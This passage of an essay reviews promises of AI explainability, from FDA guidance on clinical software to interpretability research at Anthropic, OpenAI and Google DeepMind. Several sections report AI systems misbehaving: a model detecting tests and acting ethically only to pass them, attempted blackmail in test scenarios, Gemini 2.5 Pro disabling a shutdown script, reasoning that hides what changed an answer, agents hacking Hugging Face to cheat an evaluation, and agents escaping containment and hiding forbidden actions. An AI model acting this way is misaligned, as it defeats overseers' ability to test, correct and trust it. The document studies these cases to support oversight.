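Most of this would help a doctor judge when the software is likely to fail, for example by showing that the developers had tested it on very few patients over 80. The FDA also says it helps to show how the software applied its logic to the patient, which comes closer to giving reasons for a decision. But the guidance sets no test of whether such an account matches how the software reached its result, and it allows developers to use machine learning if they describe their general approach. Its recommendations are not binding, and companies may meet the law's condition in other ways.

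The new guidance is more permissive in one respect. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes this as part of a more hands-off approach that will let more products reach the market without FDA review. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental because the underlying law has not changed.

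Congress set a condition in 2016 and did not promise that medical AI would become explainable, so this report has no promise to grade. For devices that do need authorisation, the FDA encourages companies to disclose more in their public summaries, including whether a device uses a language model, according to the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*.

In its guidance, the FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the condition, however clear its explanations are. The reason is that doctors under time pressure are more likely to follow an automated suggestion without checking it, and are unlikely to have time to review its basis. On that reading of the condition, a sepsis alert that calls for immediate treatment would remain a medical device, and its maker would have to show the FDA that it works.

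## Language models and the promise to read their workings, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without having to show an agency like the FDA that it worked. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next word. People used the same model to write software, summarise contracts and ask about symptoms, so OpenAI could not test it on everything they would ask. OpenAI also could not tell from the model's weights why it gave a particular answer.

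Some researchers hoped to change this through mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside trained networks. In 2021 a team at Anthropic compared the task to turning a compiled program back into "human-readable source code". The team wrote of "attempting" this and of what might follow "if this were possible", in a passage quoted by the blogger testingthewaters in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026). The team gave no date for this aim. Dates came later, when OpenAI set one in 2023 and Anthropic in 2025.

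### Why single neurons looked unreadable

A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network. It combines the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation, which is large when the neuron responds strongly, and passes it on. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that between 2014 and 2020 researchers found neurons with recognisable functions in image networks. One neuron detected cars, partly based on whether wheel detectors were responding lower in the picture.

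Other neurons seemed to make no sense. One in an image network called InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. When Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021, they found a few neurons they could interpret, but most responded to unrelated words and ideas.

Their explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. A made-up example with two neurons and three concepts shows how this could work.

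| Subject of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Whales | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The network checks for a subject by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that subject's row and adding the results. A text about football produces activations of 1 and 0, so the football check gives 1, while the tax and whale checks each give −0.5. If the network treats negative results as zero, it detects only football. The two neurons have stored three concepts, but a person who looks only at neuron 1 and sees −0.5 cannot tell whether the text is about tax or whales.

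This arrangement works less well when a text covers more than one subject. A text about football and tax gives activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and both checks give 0.5, which is weaker but still correct. For a text about all three subjects, the activations cancel to zero and the network detects nothing. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates the concepts

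If concepts are spread over many neurons, researchers have to find the combinations that represent them. From 2023 their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a short list of "features". For a list of activations x, it calculates

features: f = max(0, Wx + b)

reconstruction: x̂ = Vf + c

Here f has many more entries than x, and training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

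‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the activations. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The second term is necessary because the same activations can have several descriptions. In the example above, equal amounts of football, tax and whales cancel out, so the activations 0.5 and 0.87 could represent one unit each of football and tax, or two units of each plus one of whales. The features add up to 2 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the first. Using the penalty assumes that the network uses the simplest description, and we cannot test that assumption by measuring the reconstruction error.

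Researchers or another language model then label each feature based on the texts that activate it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for music that expresses discontent. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

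A feature's label, like a saliency map, might be merely plausible. Researchers can test it by changing the feature's strength and observing how the model's output changes. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature influenced its output.

The set of features as a whole was a much less faithful copy of the network. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing the real activations at one layer of a language model with the reconstruction usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several such replacements, and their errors could add up. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind,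 agreed with the general point but thought the conversion into computing power was hard to do accurately.

### From Dallas to Austin

Knowing which concepts are active does not explain how a model gets from one to the next. For that, researchers look for circuits, groups of features that act on one another. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic's researchers found that the answer took two steps:

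1. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, through a circuit for one place being located within another.
2. "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

The word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so a reader could not tell from the text alone whether the model had worked out the state or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Researchers can also test the circuit by weakening the "Texas" feature, which should make "Austin" less likely.

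This explains how the model answered one short question. By April 2025, researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions. Anthropic was trying to automate the search.

### OpenAI's four years

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment that aimed to solve the "core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI pledged the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and conceded that success was not guaranteed.

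Explanation was one part of the plan. The team wanted to automate the search for "problematic internals", or signs of trouble inside a network. OpenAI had tried automating interpretability earlier that year by having one language model write explanations of another's neurons. Cammarata, who started that project, recalls in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

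Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. The company dissolved the team less than eleven months into its four-year plan and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

### Amodei's goal for 2027, and his longer bet

Amodei's essay contains two forecasts. The first is Anthropic's goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The second is his own opinion. He would "bet strongly" that, on its current course, interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

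He compared the tool he had in mind to a brain scan. It would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again. A complete account of the model's computations would help, but the goal is to detect problems. In the terms used for earlier promises, this goal concerns when the system fails more than how it works.

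Amodei thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he was "very concerned" about deploying them without better interpretability. He called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they worked. If his earliest dates were right, such systems would be in use for three to nine years before the deadline for his longer bet.

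He expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tested and deployed its most capable models, but he did not promise to withhold a model until the scan existed. He opposed making the scans compulsory at that stage because it wasn't clear what a law should ask companies to do. Instead, he wanted companies to disclose their safety practices. He also wanted export controls on chips to China, arguing that a lead of one or two years would let democracies spend some of that time on interpretability.

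Amodei's promise is unusual because he also explained why the promised work might come too late. He had commercial reasons for optimism, since he wrote that Anthropic would try to sell interpretability to industries that place a high value on explanations. But he gave a date and stated his worry plainly, while most of the assurances of 2016 and 2017 included neither a date nor a warning.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

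Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping the method could turn any activation into something readable. At first they measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with a given number of features. They later called this a significant tactical error, because nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for the features to be useful.

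The researchers learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from readable features would hold up better on text unlike its training examples, but this was largely false. Results were similarly poor for "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

The autoencoders did help researchers discover things they had not thought to look for. For example, one set of features indicated whether a model had learned any facts about a person or place. Researchers could change the strength of these features to make the model invent an answer when it should have replied "I don't know", or give that reply to an easy question. The team concluded that autoencoders were good for exploration, but that collecting examples worked better for someone who already knew what to look for.

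On 1 December 2025, a Google DeepMind team announced that it had given up pursuing complete reverse-engineering of models and would work on problems it could test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the reasons. The researchers were "disappointed by the amount of progress" that ambitious work had made, including their own. The errors of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment doesn't show what the first part did. Newer models may also write pages of reasoning, use tools and act over many steps, which is much harder to trace than a single answer.

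AI's rapid progress was a second reason. Models had begun to show worrying behaviour that earlier ones had not, such as acting differently when tested, and researchers could now study it directly. The team thought powerful AI might be only two to five years away, and wanted research that would produce results in time to affect it.

In the announcement, the researchers claimed that one more researcher would probably do more good working on practical problems than pursuing full understanding. They did not call full understanding impossible or ask others to stop trying, and they could not rule out that more time and money would achieve it. This limited claim fits their evidence, which covered how useful existing methods had been over a few years and could not show what a better method might achieve.

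### Finding hidden goals and unmasking a test result

Partial understanding had produced results by then. In one kind of exercise, a "red team" trains a problem into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and "blue teams" who don't know what the problem is try to find it. Amodei reports that several blue teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The red team knows the right answer, which researchers testing explanations of large networks have seldom had. But a problem that arises in ordinary training may be harder to find than one implanted on purpose.

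The clearest practical success came when Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. The tests no longer measured how it would behave when it did not suspect a test.

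Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic intervened on the model's internal activity. The method, called steering, takes two prompts that differ in the concept of interest and subtracts one set of activations from the other:

v = activations for the prompt with the concept − activations for the prompt without it

The difference, v, is a direction that roughly represents the concept, here that the situation is a test. During the real tests, the researchers subtracted a multiple of v from the model's activations:

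new activations = original activations − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. A single pair of prompts supplied the most effective direction, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite all the work that had gone into them.

The 8% rate comes from Anthropic's alignment tests, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would meet such behaviour. The rate could be higher if the model were wholly unaware of being tested, because the steering only partly removed that awareness. The steering could also have disturbed something else and caused some of the bad behaviour itself, and Google DeepMind considers ruling this out a core difficulty of such work. Steering along several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to attempt blackmail in a test scenario. Still,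 a score of zero would have been dangerously reassuring, and the researchers discovered this without knowing in detail how the model recognised a test.

By 2026 researchers were also using models' internal activity to catch cheating. That July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports that models have a clear internal signal when they earn a reward by cheating. Goodfire built "probes", simple classifiers trained on labelled examples of activations, to detect this signal as the model runs. A probe can therefore detect a problem that someone has already described, but it might miss a new kind.

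### Why written reasoning is an imperfect substitute

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it seems to be an easier way to understand them because it takes no special tools, and it can work very well. Google DeepMind's researchers used it when Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut the model down partway through a set of maths problems. The written reasoning suggested that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. The researchers tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

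The test was necessary because a chain of thought, unlike MYCIN's explanations, does not come from a record of the program's steps. A language model writes its reasoning the way it writes any other text, by predicting one word after another. The written reasoning affects the answer, since the model uses its earlier words as input for the next ones. But the text does not record the calculation behind each word, and the model can reach an answer in a different way from the one it describes.

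In 2025, Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. It added hints to exam-style questions and selected the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument that left out what had changed the answer.

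An Anthropic abstract from July 2026, which appears in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, gives a possible reason for such gaps. The company's researchers found that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of a "much larger volume of automatic processing". If so, even a model that reported everything it could would leave out most of its processing.

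Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. He adds that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for spotting misbehaviour than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both companies were reporting a weakness in their own products, which makes the reports more credible. Anthropic measured what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but a model with that ability might still write it out on most real tasks. OpenAI's result is closer to the practical question, but it compares only two models. Lindsey also had a reason to stress the decline, because it strengthens the case for his team's methods. Still, the reports show that developers can't assume the next model's reasoning will be as easy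 to monitor as the last one's.

### Anthropic's own change of direction

In a piece published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. The team had focused mainly on a long-term programme aimed at "fully understanding" neural networks by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

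One reason was that written reasoning might decline, and developers who can't rely on the text need ways to monitor a model's internal activity. Another was that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people and computer systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what a model had been "thinking" when it acted, and which circumstances had driven its decision. The team also wanted to catch such behaviour during training and predict how training would affect future models. It was continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

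Google DeepMind's team had changed course a year earlier, mainly because it was disappointed with its progress. The reasons Lindsey gave were that models were in use, some had caused harm, and the company needed answers soon. This demand for answers is a consequence of deploying first, because once a system is in use, investigating its latest failure competes for researchers' time with the slower work of understanding it.

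The change could bring Amodei's 2027 goal closer, since detecting problems does not require full understanding. But investigating a known incident is easier than noticing that something is wrong. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, notes that companies were often unaware when their AI agents escaped containment in the summer of 2026.

### Whether neurons were readable all along

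Ten days before Lindsey's announcement, two other Anthropic researchers published evidence that language models were easier to read than the field had believed. Goodfire had made a stronger version of this argument in October and November. If the argument is right, researchers may have begun to give up on fully understanding the models just as it was becoming more feasible.

In 2025, before these results, Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argued that neural networks should be easier to study than living things, because researchers can inspect every part and repeat any experiment. The company guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time, so slow progress was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. It also conceded that success was "not guaranteed" and that nobody knew how much of a model's behaviour could be explained.

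Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he and others misread it. The neuron that responded to cats and cars was apparently detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor*. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been readable, but 99% to 100% were when Cammarata trained the network with later design improvements and the same size and data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one type, but did not combine unrelated concepts.

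Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models grow by adding related meanings. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might think the neuron had two unrelated jobs. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that roughly 90% of these had one main job. He warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count.

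*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the company's follow-up study of a similar model, tested this more rigorously. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in most of the model's neurons, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. So the model's predictions depend mostly on the strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also helped agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion words and word fragments.

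These are tests of faithfulness, because a description that only sounded right would give poor predictions. But random text is an easy comparison, and the detailed simulations of a neuron's behaviour worked only where its activation was high. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron responded to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and the author of a Gospel (John the Evangelist). In both cases it made the word "John" more likely. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

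They read these contributions with the J-lens, an Anthropic tool that averages gradients over many passages to show which concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better version, which works mostly by discarding groups of activations that give poor readings.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found some practical uses for readable neurons. They helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who judged those models only by their answers could easily have thought the knowledge was gone.

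Critics doubt that this changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because a reader can know what most words in a book mean without following its argument. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a single fact usually required altering many neurons, though these neurons were generally related to the fact. testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether the methods work on commercial models whose designs are secret.

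The findings weaken one of Google DeepMind's reasons for pessimism. If researchers can read neurons directly, they can avoid the errors that a sparse autoencoder introduces. The findings don't address networks that repair themselves or agents that act over thousands of steps. OpenAI seems to have taken the work seriously. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

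### How the promises stand in December 2026

| Aim or promise | Due | What had happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2027 | The company dissolved the team in May 2024 | Not yet due |
| Google DeepMind's team: reverse-engineer networks completely | No date | The team turned to practical problems | Replaced by another aim |
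| Anthropic's team: fully understand networks | No date | The team gave priority to present safety work | Replaced by another aim |
| Anthropic: "reliably detect most model problems" | 2027 | Tools found some hidden problems | Not yet due |
| Amodei: a reliable diagnostic for very advanced AI | 2030 to 2035 | Research continued | Not yet due |

OpenAI's grade is generous. The deadline has not passed, and other groups at the company took over the work, but OpenAI had also announced a dedicated team, and that part of the plan failed within a year. Someone who regards the team as the real commitment could fairly say OpenAI missed it.

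The two research teams stated aims but did not guarantee results, so "replaced" is meant as a description, not an accusation. The word fits Google DeepMind's team better than Anthropic's, which still does basic research and may return to its older programme.

Anthropic's 2027 goal will be hard to grade. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins, which is less than a month away, or before it ends. Amodei did not define "reliably" or "most", and nobody can calculate the share of a model's problems that a tool has found without knowing how many there are. A workable test could build on the hidden-goal exercises. Outsiders could implant a varied set of problems in a current model, and Anthropic could publish how many its tools found and how often they raised a false alarm.

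## Was deploying before understanding a good bet?

By the end of 2019, some researchers thought the problem of explanation was largely solved. Regina Barzilay, an MIT computer scientist who had helped build a network that predicts breast cancer from mammograms, called the black box problem "a myth" and said that many methods existed for interpreting deep learning's results, according to Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* (2019). Many did exist, but some of them drew much the same heat map after researchers had scrambled the network they were meant to explain. The table lists her claim with the other promises and claims.

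| When | Who | What they promised or claimed | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | US Senate | Rejected borrowers would learn where and how their credit was deficient | No date | Kept in a narrower form |
| 1977 | MYCIN's builders | Users could ask the program any sort of question | No date | Kept in a narrower form |
| 1996 | Craven and Shavlik | General methods for understanding trained networks | No date | Kept in a narrower form |
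| 2016 | LIME's inventors | Faithful explanations of any classifier | At once | Kept in a narrower form |
| 2016 | DARPA | Ten aims for explainable AI | 2021 | One kept, six kept in a narrower form, one replaced by another aim, two missed |
| 2017 | Google's retina team | Research into how a network reads eye photographs | No date | Kept in a narrower form |
| 2018 | Equifax | An explainable neural network for credit scoring | At once | Kept in a narrower form |
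| 2019 | Barzilay | Methods for interpreting deep learning's results | At once | Kept in a narrower form |
| 2020 | CFPB | More methods for explaining credit decisions accurately | No date | Kept in a narrower form |
| 2021 | Epic | Complete transparency into its sepsis model | At once | Kept in a narrower form |
| 2023 | OpenAI | A solution to the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2027 | Not yet due |
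| Until 2025 | Google DeepMind's team | Complete reverse-engineering of networks | No date | Replaced by another aim |
| Until 2026 | Anthropic's team | Full understanding of networks | No date | Replaced by another aim |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Reliable detection of most model problems | 2027 | Not yet due |
| 2025 | Amodei | A reliable diagnostic for very advanced AI | 2030 to 2035 | Not yet due |

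Most of these promises produced something, but usually less than their wording suggested. The only one kept in full was DARPA's promise of a collection of software that people can use to look for explanations. Google's retina team and the CFPB are borderline cases, because neither promised to do the work itself.

### Late explanations and failed systems

A late or partial explanation doesn't make deployment a mistake, since a system can do useful work for years without being explained. Mellon Bank's network caught far more card fraud than the bank's old rules had, although nobody could interpret it, and a false alarm led only to a phone call. A simple model can also perform poorly, as Epic's logistic regression for sepsis did.

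Whether deploying before understanding was a good bet depended largely on how soon people found out about mistakes and how much harm the mistakes had done by then. A bank usually learns within days whether a purchase was genuine. Hospitals used Epic's model for about three years before the Michigan test appeared. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, they harmed a company that had no say in how OpenAI tested them.

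Deploying first was therefore a good bet for fraud alerts, and probably for photo search, but a poor one for sepsis alerts. This way of counting makes the bet look better than it was, though, because a system with a flaw that nobody has looked for counts as a success. Epic's sepsis model would still count as one if Wong and colleagues had not tested it.

### Inventions that came before their theory

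In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received an award for an influential older paper at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi called machine learning "alchemy" because it relied on tricks that worked well but people understood poorly (Windows on Theory, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, 2018). Yann LeCun of Facebook replied the next day that the comparison was "insulting" and "wrong" (Synced, 2017).

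In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun argued that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them. His examples included the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

LeCun also thought that researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years because they insisted on theory. The networks worked well in many situations, but there was no mathematical guarantee that training them would succeed. He compared this insistence to looking for lost car keys under a street light while knowing that they are somewhere else.

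Rahimi and Recht agreed with more of this than the exchange suggested, and nobody involved proposed holding back a product. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi accepted that alchemical methods speed up the work, and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could learn from. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) wrote that the pair wanted "more effort in justification, not less invention". They complained that researchers adjust a network's design until the usual training method works on it, so a better training method can then do worse on new data.

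LeCun's history is a good argument for letting researchers work on things they can't yet explain, but a weaker one for relying on an explanation to arrive, because the time it took to get one varied so much. Johannes Kepler published an account of how telescopes work in 1611, about three years after the first ones appeared. Steam engines had pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of them in 1824. For computers, some of the theory came first, since Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

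The list also leaves out what went wrong before and after the explanations came. The boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded in 1865, four decades after Carnot's theory, and more than 1,100 people died. His theory describes how much work an engine can get from heat, and it does not help people find a weak boiler the way inspection and pressure tests can.

Windows on Theory compares another field, cryptography before its modern theory, to alchemy. Mary, Queen of Scots, wrote in cipher to people plotting against Elizabeth I. Her correspondents could read the cipher, but so could Elizabeth's codebreakers, and the letters helped convict Mary in 1586. A cipher can seem to work every day after it has been broken, and a model can likewise seem to work if nobody counts its mistakes.

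A theory of deep learning might not help a patient or borrower much either. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* quotes Anders Søgaard's distinction between "training opacity", when experts cannot say how the training data produced the weights, and "inference opacity", when they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. LeCun and Rahimi were arguing mainly about training, whereas a patient who has just received a diagnosis or a borrower who has just been refused a loan wants to know why their own input led to that output.

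### What stood in for an explanation of aspirin

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that deploying an opaque model can be justified if it works, just as prescribing a drug can. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and after half a century of using lithium, they still aren't sure why it steadies mood. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes London's conclusion that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless those models benefit patients enough to make up for the lost accuracy.

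London also pointed out that an explanation can be plausible and easy to follow and still do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this belief was false.

He also drew an unusual lesson from the asthma rule, that each system should be used only for the decisions it has been tested on. That is sound advice, but someone has to notice that predicting deaths under standard care differs from deciding who needs that care. In the pneumonia project, people noticed because they could read the rule.

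The comparison with drugs depends heavily on trials. By London's figures, about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there. He wanted AI systems to be tested in trials against standard care too, on outcomes that matter to patients. Few have been through anything similar. Most AI devices on the FDA's list were cleared as substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, and ChatGPT needed no agency's approval.

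Doctors' experience with a drug accumulates because the molecule stays the same. Upstart gave up legal protection so that it could change its credit model sooner, and AI companies often replace a language model within months. Evidence about an old version of a model may not apply to the new one.

Aspirin and lithium are also examples drawn from the drugs that stayed in use. Thalidomide went on sale in 1957 as a sedative, and more than 10,000 babies were born with malformed limbs or other damage before its makers withdrew it. Researchers did not identify the main protein it acts on until 2010. In the early 1980s, some eighty years after aspirin went on sale, doctors linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can kill children. They found the link by comparing sick children with others, and warnings followed without a full explanation of the mechanism. This supports London's view that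 evidence from use can replace an explanation, but the evidence took decades to appear.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* describes a similar defence based on MRI scanners, which clinicians use routinely without being able to explain how they work. But physicists can explain them, so a hospital can consult someone who understands the machine if a scan looks strange, whereas nobody can tell it why a neural network produced a particular output.

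Hatherley and colleagues accept the drug argument against a complete ban on opaque models. Their main reply is that greater accuracy doesn't automatically improve health. Experts who see an algorithm make a mistake often stop following it, especially if they can't understand it, so a slightly less accurate model that doctors use might save more patients than a more accurate one they ignore. This is plausible, but they offer it as a possibility and describe no trial that has shown it. They also cite research in which members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put explanations ahead of accuracy in health care than in other areas.

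*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that opacity deprives patients of answers to key questions about their treatment, a harm that would not appear in any count of cures. A doctor who prescribes lithium can't explain how it works, but can usually explain why this patient should take it. If the diagnosis comes from an opaque AI system, the doctor may not be able to explain why the patient should have the treatment either.

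### Hinton's black-box surgeon

Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto team won the 2012 ImageNet contest, objected that people can't explain their own judgements, so he saw no reason to hold a network to a higher standard. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he writes a "2" and asks what makes it a two. Whatever features people name, he can write another 2 that has none of them. Radiologists recognise tumours in much the same way.

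Hospitals, however, rely on examinations, second readings and a licence that a radiologist can lose, rather than on radiologists' accounts of how they see. Different radiologists also tend to make different mistakes, while a network repeats the same mistake at every hospital that uses it. Hinton's objection is a good reason not to demand more explanation from machines than from people, but it doesn't weaken the case for supervising machines.

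On 20 February 2020 Hinton asked on Twitter whether an AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works but cures 90% of cancer patients should be illegal, when the alternative is a human surgeon who cures 80%. In *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, Blunt quotes a reply from the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who asked about the 10% the AI does not cure. The AI's training data might have included too many white men, and its results might be worse for Black people and women.

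For example, suppose the AI cures 95% of patients in a group that makes up 80% of the total, but only 70% of the other patients, for an average of 90%. The human surgeon cures 80% of both groups. Sending the smaller group to the human and the larger group to the AI would cure 92% of patients overall. A hospital could find this out by counting cures in each group, without knowing how the AI works. Blunt also wants more detailed outcome data.

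Hinton's question also depends on knowing the 90% figure, but a developer's own figure may not hold elsewhere, and Epic's did not. David Naylor, the physician who worked with Hinton on explaining deep learning to doctors, said the belief in "randomized trials for everything" was one of the forces slowing adoption. He said of most such tools, "They're not reasonably subject to the same type of testing", though he wanted careful validation. If he is right, the comparison with drugs is much weaker. Hinton has since asked for more testing, at least of chatbots. According to The Daily Beast, he said the very least governments could do was insist on it.

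### Intellectual debt

The Berkman Klein Center's *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019) quotes a passage in which Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, worries about "what will happen when A.I. gets it right". He calls an answer that works without an explanation "intellectual debt" because, like a loan, it is useful now but leaves a burden for later. He thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. In his view such debt is often worth taking on, but he worries about what happens when it accumulates.

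One risk of deploying things before understanding them is that they can interact in ways nobody predicted. Ten drugs make 45 possible pairs, and 100 drugs make 4,950, not counting groups of three or more. Someone who knows how two drugs work can often predict whether they will interact badly. Without that knowledge, people have to test each pair or wait for patients to fall ill.

Software can interact in the same way. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two sellers on Amazon asking more than $1.7 million each for an ordinary used book about flies. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other responded with 1.27059 times the first's. Each full round therefore multiplied the prices by

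0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $50 book passes $1.7 million in 44 rounds. Each rule can be stated in a sentence, so opacity did not cause this failure. But anyone who saw both rules could have predicted the failure with a calculator, which would not be possible with two pricing networks that nobody could read.

Zittrain's second worry is that an unexplained system gives no warning when conditions change. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, and Google's image network classified it as guacamole. His third worry is that universities will follow industry in pursuing answers and neglect the theories that explain them.

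The failures in lending and hospitals mostly involved one model at a time, so they offer little evidence about how models interact. The closest case is Epic's sepsis model, whose alerts could reflect what doctors already suspected. Zittrain's argument about large numbers of opaque systems acting on one another is still mainly a forecast, though companies now run hundreds of AI agents.

### Whether success removes the pressure to explain

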